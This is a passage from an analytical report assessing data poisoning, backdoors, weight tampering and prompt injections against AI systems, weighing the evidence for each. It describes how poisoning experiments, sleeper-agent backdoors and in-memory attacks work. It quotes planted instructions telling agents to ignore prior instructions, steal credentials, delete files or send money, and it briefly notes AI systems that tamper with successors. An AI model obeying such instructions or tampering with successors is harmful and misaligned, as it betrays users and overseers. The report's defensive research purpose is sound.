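*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) considers how governments might use such attacks. INSS published the memorandum with support from Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate. Hershkovitz argues that poisoning differs from the two established ways to attack a country through its computers, hacking and propaganda. Hackers usually have to get into a protected system, and propagandists have to get people to read something. An attacker who poisons a public dataset or a free model has to do neither, because the victims download it themselves while building their own systems.

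The danger grows as more organisations build on the same material. Hershkovitz says that defence and intelligence agencies often take a public model and train it further for their own work, so a flaw that someone planted in the public model could end up in a classified system. Human analysts may not catch the error, because they read the same Wikipedia articles and news sites that the model learned from. If those sources are corrupt, an analyst who checks the model's answer against them will find the same error.

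Hershkovitz pays particular attention to dormant attacks, whose trigger could be something that appears only in a war, such as a certain kind of radio interference or the conditions that sensors meet during mobilisation. The attacker could then plant the backdoor years ahead, and peacetime tests would find nothing. This would weaken deterrence, because a government can't threaten to retaliate for something it hasn't detected. Suspicion alone could also do damage if commanders who no longer trusted their systems slowed down or stopped using them. It seems to follow that an enemy might get some of the benefit merely by claiming to have poisoned a model.

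The strategic reasoning is better than the evidence behind it. Hershkovitz concludes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and presents four cases as real-world examples. Two are demonstrations by researchers, one on Wikipedia and an image dataset, the other on a model for drug doses. The third is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 users taught it to post racist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Only the fourth, a network of pro-Russian news sites called Pravda, resembles a state campaign, and the presence of its links on Wikipedia doesn't show that it has affected a chatbot's answers.

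Hershkovitz expects the effects of a dormant attack to look like ordinary error or the gradual decline of an ageing model, so neither a lack of known incidents nor a run of errors would be strong evidence of whether a model has been attacked. An army that suspects a dormant backdoor needs a way to look for it before a war starts.

### Deceiving machines on the battlefield

Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attacker who puts a backdoor in an American autonomous drone. The drone passes every test, but it malfunctions or does not attack when it detects a particular marking on the battlefield. The enemy could then protect its vehicles by painting the marking on them.

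Painting the marking on vehicles would be easier than gaining access to a weapons manufacturer's data or software, which an attacker would have to do first. Planting pictures on the open web may not be enough, because the manufacturer may not train its drones on them. Repeated use would also make the backdoor easier to discover. After several drones had failed to attack vehicles with the same marking, soldiers would probably notice, and engineers could photograph the marking and test for it. The backdoor therefore looks more useful for one decisive day of fighting than for a long war.

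An army can also deceive an AI system that nobody has tampered with. Hershkovitz describes researchers who put a small sticker on a stop sign and made a vision model classify it as a speed-limit sign. He uses this to illustrate a trigger, but the researchers hadn't poisoned anything and had only changed the input to an ordinary model. This is also an attempt to make someone else's AI system do what the attacker wants, and there are reports of it from an actual war.

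In late August 2023, satellites photographed Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings. An early article, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, suggested that the tyres might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse cruise missiles that compare sensor images with a stored picture. It added that nobody knew how well this worked. Other observers thought the tyres were shields against drones.

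A year later The War Zone announced, in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, that it had been right about the tyres. It cited Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East. At a public discussion in September 2024, Moore said that if you put tyres on an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She was arguing that troops should be able to retrain their own models quickly, and imagined an adversary who switches to another covering as soon as the model has learned about tyres.

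A senior official described what tyres on aircraft do to vision models, and talked as though an enemy might use them for that purpose. The War Zone's quotes from her include no evidence of what the Russian air force intended. Business Insider reported her more cautiously, as saying that the tactic can confuse weapons. Russia had not explained the tyres, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. Deception is still the most likely explanation, since tyres would make poor armour and Ukraine was acquiring missiles with infrared imaging seekers at the time. But The War Zone doesn't identify any weapon that missed a bomber because of them. The tyres are also only a partial precedent for attacks on AI, because a seeker that matches an image against a stored library might not use machine learning.

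Russian trucks offer a clearer example of an attack on model outputs. In *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026), Newdick describes heavy trucks that appeared around the end of May with white zebra stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint, wheels included. By then, Ukraine was using AI to help drones find trucks far behind the front. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning it no longer resembles the pictures the drone's software learned from.

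It is uncertain whether the stripes have saved any lorries. According to a comment in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and software and whether the drone carries a thermal camera. Newdick points out that a striped lorry is very conspicuous to people, and that a human operator often still approves the strike. According to Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), people were still flying the battlefield drones remotely in July. Humphreys expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until engineers retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Newdick suggests that drones might then search for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

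An army that wants enemy drones to miss its lorries has good reason to try paint before asking an intelligence service for a backdoor in the drones' model. Paint requires no access to training data, and the army can change it faster than the enemy can retrain the model.

### Would a government choose it?

Banerjee and Aarne still consider states the most likely attackers, because they have the money, the skills and strategic reasons to try. Poisoning a model is attractive to an intelligence service because it can affect every customer who uses the model, while breaking into a ministry compromises only that ministry. Governments are also using AI more. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used it daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the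 year to August 2023, though this includes money the department may never spend.

Attacks on model outputs are also attractive because they are deniable. Pleasants (2026), a captain in the US Army Reserve, argues in *When AI Turns Against the Machine* that a factory inspection system which lets faulty parts through leaves no trace to distinguish an attack from a software defect. He adds that a poisoned model can do harm for months or years without anything that looks like an act of war.

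Pleasants's main precedent is Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. In October 2022 it used the grid's own control software to trip circuit breakers at Ukrainian substations, in an attack timed to coincide with a mass missile strike. Pleasants claims that data poisoning works in the same way, but the comparison is poor because the hackers were already inside the system and could choose their moment. Someone who poisons training data can't decide when a developer will train or release a model, although a trigger would restore some control over timing. If anything, Sandworm's success is an argument for ordinary hacking. The only evidence Pleasants offers that a state is preparing such attacks against AI is his statement that Chinese research into them is "plausibly underway".

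Uncertainty about results is a strong argument against planting poisoned data as a method of attack. A spy who steals a password finds out at once whether it works, but one who seeds the web with poisoned text may wait a year and never know whether it had any effect. Governments do pursue cheap projects with poor odds, so crude poisoning of public data remains plausible. It is less plausible that a government would rely on it for an important operation.

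Attackers also risk exposure. Banerjee and Aarne note that a state caught attacking American companies risks sanctions and retaliation, and that even rich intelligence services have a limited stock of unknown software flaws and may not want to use them on this kind of attack. If an attack reaches more victims, more people could notice it, and once someone does, the developer can withdraw the model and end the operation everywhere at once.

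A recruited employee would remove much of the uncertainty. They could see how the filters work and put material into post-training data, which Banerjee and Aarne suspect companies check less thoroughly than text from the web. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely and note that these overlap with attacks by states, since intelligence services recruit staff. A state recruiting an insider seems more credible than the flood of public code in their 2028 story. Companies also already know how to guard against it, for example by requiring a second person to approve changes to a dataset.

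### Would criminals bother?

Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups, which they rate as moderately likely to attempt an attack on integrity but less likely than a state to succeed. They expect these groups to rely on crude poisoning of public data. The remaining entry is AI systems that develop goals of their own and tamper with their successors. The list omits criminal gangs because ransomware and theft pay better, although many gangs are better hackers than most terrorists.

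In a footnote, Banerjee and Aarne consider how a criminal might profit from poisoning a language model. If investment funds relied on the model for analysis, the criminal could make it too favorable about certain shares, buy them, and sell after the funds had pushed up the price. But he couldn't predict how much the model would affect real trades, or when. Regulators also watch for unusual dealing, and there are easier ways to steal. This argument is persuasive for attacks that alter the weights of a leading model.

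Banerjee and Aarne's analysis is narrower than it appears because it deals with changes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They mention a malicious system prompt only in passing, and leave out retrieved web pages, instructions hidden in emails and documents, and the tools connected to an agent. A criminal using those routes can find out within minutes whether the trick has worked by asking the assistant a question.

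Criminals may also find smaller models worth attacking. Hershkovitz counts criminals among the likely attackers and gives the example of a bank's fraud detector poisoned to overlook illicit payments. The attackers would profit directly, and the model is probably far from frontier-level, so his view doesn't really contradict that of Banerjee and Aarne. He also says that criminal groups now rent out poisoned datasets and models as a service. That may be true, but the sources for his account of criminals are weak evidence for it. He cites academic papers on attack methods, a company blog, a web article and some predictions for 2025, but no prosecution or investigated incident.

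The argument from cost may not last either. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to give terrorists hacking abilities that once required a state's resources, and the same tools would help criminals. If an agent can do most of the technical work of poisoning a model, a gang no longer needs a large payoff to justify the attack. The attack could still fail, because even a skilled agent can't make a developer train on a particular page.

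## Laboratory experiments on poisoned and altered models

Researchers can train their own model on a particular page, which an attacker can't force a developer to do. They know from the start that someone planted the text and that the model trained on it, which answers the first two of the five questions. Their experiments examine the third question, whether the model's outputs change, along with how much poisoned text that takes and whether the change lasts.

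### How many documents it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, in the largest experiments on poisoned pre-training to that point. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger models need more text, so the researchers gave each model about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio. The smallest models learned from about 12 billion tokens and the largest from 260 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text.

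The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random points. Each document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. They wanted to create a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Researchers can measure this effect as soon as pre-training ends, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests often shows up only after the model has learned to follow instructions.

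The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, the passage has a perplexity of 20, and less predictable text scores higher. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

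The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, somewhat more than the 1,150 that Banerjee and Aarne assumed in their calculation about filters. Their share of the training data was therefore:

- poisoned text: 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens
- share for the 600-million-parameter model: 420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%
- share for the 13-billion-parameter model: 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it learned the backdoor just as well, at a similar stage of training and after a similar number of poisoned documents.

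Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data. In a 2024 study, for example, Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of it. An attacker who needed that share would have to plant far more text in a larger model's training data:

- 12 billion tokens of training text: about 7,000 poisoned documents
- 260 billion tokens: about 155,000
- 100 trillion tokens, the size of Banerjee and Aarne's imagined model: about 60 million

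If 250 documents are enough however much text a model is trained on, adding more text gives no protection, as it would if attackers needed to poison a fixed share. Collecting the extra text from more websites also gives attackers more places to plant documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model.

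### More useful behaviours

A fraudster who wants a model to give out a particular phone number needs more control over its output than an attack that produces gibberish provides. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a more precise change on Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned text between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents the model had been trained on. Phrases that resembled the trigger seldom caused the switch.

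They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones the attack needed. An attacker might want this kind of backdoor, but an outsider would need access to the fine-tuning data. The researchers note that how feasible this is in practice has been studied less than it has for web pages.

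In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested an attack closer to the fraudster's aim, making a model put content of their choice into its answers to one kind of request, without any trigger phrase. The requests were for creative writing, such as a poem based on a title, and the planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some versions the model had to use one fixed word, such as "Guatemala", and in others it could use any member of a category, such as any Central American country. They fine-tuned 12 public models, with between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples plus 10 poisoned ones.

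For poems, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of outputs on average. Sun and colleagues stress that 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable configuration. But each model had 16 configurations, and an attacker who couldn't test the finished model wouldn't know which one would work best. The average is a better guide to what such an attacker could expect. The models also trained on each poisoned example up to six times.

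The attack was hard to notice because the planted content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated requests on average, and scores on three standard tests changed by about one percentage point. But a developer who requested and read a few dozen poems would probably have noticed the repeated word.

There is no correct country for a poem, but the bank has a real number that the fraudster's would have to displace. Neither experiment measured how many false pages are needed to outweigh a well-documented fact.

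### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues found that larger models needed no more poisoned data than smaller ones. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues had studied fine-tuning in models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They concluded that larger models are more susceptible, because they learn harmful behaviour more quickly from a small amount of poisoned data.

The two results are fairly consistent. A large model usually trains on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. These effects may have roughly cancelled out in the pre-training experiments. If so, a large model trained on the same amount of clean text as a small one should be easier to poison, which is broadly what Bowen and colleagues found.

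Sun and colleagues report no consistent relationship between size and vulnerability, but their results within individual model families are closer to Bowen's than this suggests. Average success on poems in the Qwen-2 family rose from 30.1% for the smallest model to 52.2% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 47.6% at 32 billion. The larger model was also more vulnerable in the Qwen-3 pair and slightly more vulnerable in the Llama pair, but the smaller model was more vulnerable in the Gemma pair. Companies train their models differently, which could easily hide a modest effect of size when models from different companies are compared. The trend within families could also be due to chance, because each family has so few models.

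None of these experiments suggests that size protects a model. The evidence that larger models are much more vulnerable is weaker, and may depend on the behaviour the attacker wants to teach.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Post-training could weaken or remove a backdoor that a model learned in pre-training, even if nobody knows it is there.

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on this. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and code with security holes when it gave the next. The behaviour survived the safety training that was standard at the time, and it was more persistent in larger models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could backfire by teaching them to recognise the real trigger more precisely.

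The result surprised many people in the field, because developers had hoped that safety training would remove bad behaviour whatever its source. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can be difficult to remove. But Hubinger and colleagues installed the behaviour themselves after pre-training, with full control of the model, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether an outsider could plant a backdoor by publishing web pages.

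Later studies tested conditions closer to those an outsider would face. Yiming Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors during pre-training and reported that the kind that produces gibberish survived two common forms of post-training. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues point out that the larger ones were trained on less text than is usual for their size. In a test by Souly and colleagues, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text. How quickly it weakened depended in a complicated way on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

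Souly and colleagues didn't put their models through realistic post-training. They call the earlier findings inconclusive and say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. This is a large gap, because a backdoor produced by 250 documents might be present at the end of pre-training but useless to an attacker by the time customers get the model.

Poisoning can also spread from one model to another through distillation, the common practice of training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chaudhari and colleagues in which biases from as few as 25 poisoned examples passed to the smaller model and grew stronger. A company could therefore inherit a planted bias without handling the poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite research suggesting that some poisoning can get past filters on training data.

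### Changing a model in memory

An attacker who can reach the computer that runs a model doesn't need to influence its training. When the model starts up, the server copies its weights from a stored file into working memory, and the model uses that copy to answer questions. A checksum can confirm that the file is genuine even when the copy in memory has been altered. The security firm Eclypsium calls this an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

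Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack in October 2026 on an Nvidia computing platform. According to 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* ("AI hardware flaws could let attackers manipulate chatbots"), the firm's researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. The article also describes an altered model that advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute and that users would notice nothing.

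The attack requires a great deal of access. Kalaycı (2026) explains in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* ("AI hardware can be hacked") that the attacker must first reach either the data processing unit, a chip that typically handles a server's network traffic, or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which staff manage the server remotely. Some security settings must also be off. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change code and data in the machine's memory.

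Neither 何 nor Kalaycı reports a success rate, how much the Taiwan forecast changed, or how many unrelated answers also changed. The number of unrelated changes matters because an alteration that also damaged the model's arithmetic or grammar would be easier to notice. The "less than a minute" presumably doesn't include the time needed to get into the server or decide which weights to change.

Two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings for CNN and thought them credible. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory protections block this kind of attack. Eclypsium answered that the protections work only if operators configure and use them properly. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Eclypsium sells hardware and firmware protection and Nvidia has announced its own security platform. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*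 (2026) also describes Nvidia as a partner in the demonstration. The two positions are compatible, because the attack can work on a badly configured server and fail on a well-configured one. The demonstration doesn't show how many AI data centres have the necessary protections switched off.

Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change in memory could make a model used by software developers choose "an unsafe dependency", meaning an outside component with a security flaw (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). This would have much the same effect as the poisoned coding model in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 story, but the attacker would not need to plant a quarter of a million files. The effect would probably end when the operator restarted the server and loaded a clean copy of the model, unless the intruder still had access and could change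 it again. An intruder with that much access also has simpler options, such as changing the system prompt in memory.

Damaging a model is much easier than steering it. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack that flips a single bit (a stored 0 or 1) in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor. Computers commonly store a model's weights in a form of scientific notation, with an exponent that sets each weight's scale. In a common 16-bit format, changing the highest bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. One weight that large can overwhelm the rest of the calculation. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports that one flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. By Banerjee and Aarne's distinction, this is sabotage, which is useless to a fraudster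 who needs the assistant to keep working.

Ordinary software flaws can also let an outsider alter a model. In August 2026 Nvidia patched a serious flaw in its NemoClaw software after researchers used the flaw to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. They made a lasting change to a model's behaviour, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026). The researchers used DNS rebinding, in which a website gets a visitor's browser to contact software on a private network. This is far easier than taking control of a server's management hardware, though a fix to one program can block it.

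### Compromising the user's account or browser

An attacker can also compromise a model's user without touching the model or its servers. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) studied how a criminal might get ChatGPT to give a programmer code with security flaws. They assumed that the attacker has no access to OpenAI's systems, training data or weights, and that the programmer uses AI-written code without much checking. They built two versions of the attack.

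In the first version, the attacker needs the victim's ChatGPT login. ChatGPT's Custom Instructions feature adds a user's standing preferences to every prompt, and an attacker who logs in can change these preferences to favour insecure code. In June 2025, Ryu and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent no alert when someone changed these instructions, even from another continent. Victims could find the change only by checking their settings.

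The second version uses a malicious browser extension, which needs permission to read the ChatGPT page, use the clipboard and contact the attacker's server. It can alter the request before it reaches the model, or alter the code on its way back to the user. If it alters only the returning code, OpenAI's records would show nothing wrong, as with the display code in the haulage example. The victim still receives bad code that appears to come from ChatGPT, so this can be called an attack on a model's outputs, though in a slightly loose sense.

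The two versions could plant flaws from 13 categories in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. The researchers then tested 21 people with experience in programming and security. Seven of the eight who faced the altered instructions missed the planted flaws, as did 10 of the 13 who faced the extension. Because the samples were so small, a standard statistical estimate suggests that the true proportion of similar people who would miss the flaws could be anywhere from about half to more than 90% in either group. Even if only about half missed them, the attack would be useful to a criminal.

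The participants' failure means that human review is a weak defence against both planted and accidental flaws. It doesn't mean that the planted ones were unusually well hidden, because programmers also miss plenty of flaws that nobody planted. The study supports one assumption in the 2028 story, that people will install flawed code without noticing. The scale is very different, because a stolen login affects one account, though a popular extension could reach many more people.

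### From the laboratory to an operation

Souly and colleagues could be sure that all 250 of their documents reached the model, but someone who publishes pages on the web cannot. Each document also ended in hundreds of random tokens, which would have made it easy to filter out. Pages that teach a plausible falsehood would be harder to filter out, but 250 of them might not be enough. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data.

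Researchers also choose the trigger and type it in themselves. The fraudster in the haulage company example has to rely on the clerk to type it, and a clerk won't ask about a blocked payment using a nonsense phrase. A clerk would type a natural trigger, such as the bank's name, but genuine pages would then compete with the fraudster's again. The fraudster could instead put a nonsense phrase on a web page that the assistant retrieves, but could just as well put the false number there, without poisoning the training data. Backdoors with obscure triggers are more useful to someone who controls part of the input for other reasons, such as an intelligence service with a recruit inside a software company.

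The models were also small. The amount of training text varied by a factor of 22 across the four main model sizes, and a training set of 100 trillion tokens would be about 385 times as large as the largest one used. The flat trend suggests that the number of poisoned documents needed wouldn't grow much, and even ten times as many would be only 2,500. The lack of realistic post-training is a more serious limitation than size, because developers post-train every commercial chatbot.

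Experimenters can try again when an attack fails. Souly and colleagues trained their models with three amounts of poison and measured the results at many points during training. An outsider gets one attempt per model and has to keep the planted pages from being noticed until the developer releases the model. Eclypsium had Nvidia's cooperation, but a real intruder would have to get past the data centre's security staff to reach the management hardware, and those staff may record who connects to it.

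The EviLLM attack is the closest to what criminals could do now. Ryu and colleagues point out that criminals already trade stolen passwords and distribute malicious extensions; in one breach, they compromised extensions with 2.6 million users. These attackers don't have to guess what a developer will train on, and they can test their instructions on their own account first. But the victim could discover the attack by opening the settings page, and OpenAI could start emailing users whenever their instructions change.

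## Searches of the web for planted instructions

Someone who plants text on the web can't be sure that a model will read it, but researchers can look for it because web pages are public. Instructions to AI systems are easier to find than poisoned training data because they usually address the AI directly. In 2026 several teams searched large parts of the web for such instructions and found thousands, most of which were jokes, advertising or attempts to keep bots away.

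### Google's search of a web archive

Google used Common Crawl, a public archive of the English-speaking web that takes a new snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages every month. Its threat researchers narrowed these down in three steps:

1. Software picked out pages with phrases that are common in prompt injections, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Google's model Gemini read the suspicious text and judged what it was for, and whether it belonged to the rest of the page or looked out of place.
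3. People reviewed what Gemini had classified.

The later steps were necessary because most pages that matched a phrase were harmless. Many were research papers, blog posts or security articles that quoted attacks to explain them. For example, *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, opens with a request that AI agents not follow the commands it quotes. A scanner would find both sample attacks and a real instruction to machines on that page.

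Google doesn't give a false-alarm rate, but a similar search suggests how high it can be. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of posts on GitHub, where programmers share code, for certain phrases. Of the 123 candidates left after some filtering, 116 were false alarms, including 53 where ordinary English happened to match a phrase and 29 security discussions. The share is this high because real injections are rare, as in the earlier example of a million web pages.

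Classifiers can also miss attacks. The model in Nakibly and Babo's main study labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the model had put in a milder category. Gemini may well have made both kinds of mistake. Google's reviewers could correct the false alarms, but they could find the missed attacks only by reading text that Gemini had judged harmless.

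Google sorted most of what remained into a few categories. Some instructions were pranks, such as one to tweet like a bird, and others offered helpful guidance, such as a request to add context to a summary. Some businesses told assistants to promote them over their competitors. Other site owners wanted to keep AI agents out, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading.

The malicious category covered attempts to steal or destroy data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that some pages told an AI system to collect credentials and send them to an email address. Google found few advanced attempts at theft, even though researchers had published working methods in 2025. It describes the example it gives as a website author's experiment. Other pages told the assistant to delete every file on the user's machine,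 which Google thought unlikely to succeed.

When Google repeated the scan on several snapshots, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't say how many cases that was, and a 32% rise from 25 to 33, for example, could easily be chance. Snapshots also vary in size, and a single site can repeat the same text on hundreds of pages. The figure is therefore weak evidence of a trend, although interest in attacking AI agents is probably growing as more people use them.

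The archive also leaves out much of what agents read. Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers, which excludes most social media, and it contains no private emails or company documents. A careful attacker can show the planted text only to AI agents and send ordinary crawlers a clean page. The archive is therefore likely to contain more clumsy attacks than skilled ones, and Google warns that there may be more sophisticated attacks than the ones it saw.

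### A scam advertisement and ten web pages

Unit 42 used telemetry, the records that a security firm collects automatically from its own systems, to identify 22 techniques for hiding planted instructions or wording them persuasively. The most common purpose of the instructions was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

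In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a case from the third group, a web page that advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts, most of them invisible to human visitors. In them, the page's author told any AI system checking the advertisement to approve it, and claimed that a compliance team had already validated the content. The author repeated the message in several languages and encodings, presumably hoping that at least one version would work.

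The purpose is fairly clear, because the page was meant to sell something and an honest seller has no need to deceive a reviewer. It is much less clear whether the attempt worked, since Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad-checking system, and it doesn't establish that an AI reviewer ever read this page. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a similar attempt to influence the company's AI-based detection of malicious code through scripts on its own platform.

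Another security firm, Forcepoint, published ten cases soon afterwards. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes pages containing instructions for AI agents to reveal secret keys, delete backups or send money. One of the ten sites, already on Unit 42's list, had instructions to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani calls it a weaponised payload ready for immediate use.

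Several of the ten look more like games or jokes. The page that asks for a secret key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players call the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Another page tells the assistant to write a poem about corn instead of its normal answer. A third has a label in its code that includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is meant as cover in case someone inspects the code, but the simpler explanation seems to be that the page is a joke.

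Sewani also argues that the same wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". A much larger academic study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026), gives a reason to doubt this. Khodayari and Acharya searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Further cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

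Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of these cases. The most widespread, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared on 373 sites. People evidently copy this text from one another even when it has no criminal use, so shared wording is poor evidence of an organised group. Another template, an instruction to send users to a particular site, appeared 1,262 times on a single site. It closely resembles one of Sewani's ten cases.

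### "Actively weaponized" or mostly pranks?

Unit 42 and Sewani both say that the technique is being "actively weaponized", while Google mostly describes experiments and pranks. The three companies give these different accounts even though they were looking at the same web within a few months of one another.

The data probably explain part of the difference. A security firm's products mostly scan pages that its customers visit or that have already been flagged as suspicious. Such a collection should contain more scams than a general archive does, and it would be likely to include pages like the advertisement for glasses. Even so, Unit 42's largest category was irrelevant output, which it rates as low in severity and "playful, protective or non-malicious" in intent.

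Differences in definitions probably matter more. Google and Unit 42 both found commands to delete data. Google classed them as malicious but thought them unlikely to work, and said that most of the people who wrote them seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Unit 42 rated them critical, its highest grade, because it grades an injection by the harm it would do if it succeeded. It uses this standard because defenders can seldom see which injections succeed. By this standard, a one-line comment telling an agent to delete its database is more severe than the advertisement with 24 hidden messages.

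The share of Khodayari and Acharya's cases that count as offensive depends heavily on the definition. They include self-promotion, data theft and attempts to make a model produce rubbish, which makes up to two-thirds of their cases offensive. If only attempts to steal data or run harmful commands count, the total is 170 cases out of 15,387, or about 1%. Only 13 of those were attempts to steal data.

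All three companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Unit 42's report lists the Palo Alto Networks products that protect against these attacks, and Sewani's ends with a similar notice for Forcepoint's customers. Google makes AI assistants that browse the web, so it benefits if people think the web is fairly safe for those assistants. Its prediction that attacks will grow in scale and sophistication does not serve that interest.

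Commercial interest seems to have affected the headlines more than the findings. Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "already experimenting", which is nearly what Google says. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares Google's report with Forcepoint's and notes that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Unit 42 is right to say "weaponized" if the word means that somebody has planted text intended to do harm, but it hasn't shown that the text has harmed anyone. AI News went further, telling its readers that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents". It attributed the warning to Google, whose article doesn't report any hijacked agents.

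### Scans since April 2026

Later searches covered places that the earlier ones had largely missed. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined headers, the technical information that a server sends with each page and that browsers don't display. In 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 snapshot, 7,959 sites sent a header written for AI systems. Almost all of these headers pointed agents to another resource. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of the attempts were pranks. Andrews's employer, the security firm Signals Corps, also read llms.txt, a file that site owners write for AI systems, on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts on two.

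Nakibly and Babo studied GitHub and found rarer but more skilful attacks. They searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to AI agents. They confirmed 2,281 cases of hidden text aimed at AI. Two-thirds were notes that software projects had left for their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items searched.

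More than half of the 43 attacks addressed a particular agent that the targeted project used, for example to sort incoming bug reports. Nine included the names of that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's configuration first. The most common aim was to steal passwords or access tokens. In July 2026, an ordinary-looking bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a programming assistant, contained a hidden instruction for the agent that checks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place from which it could later leak.

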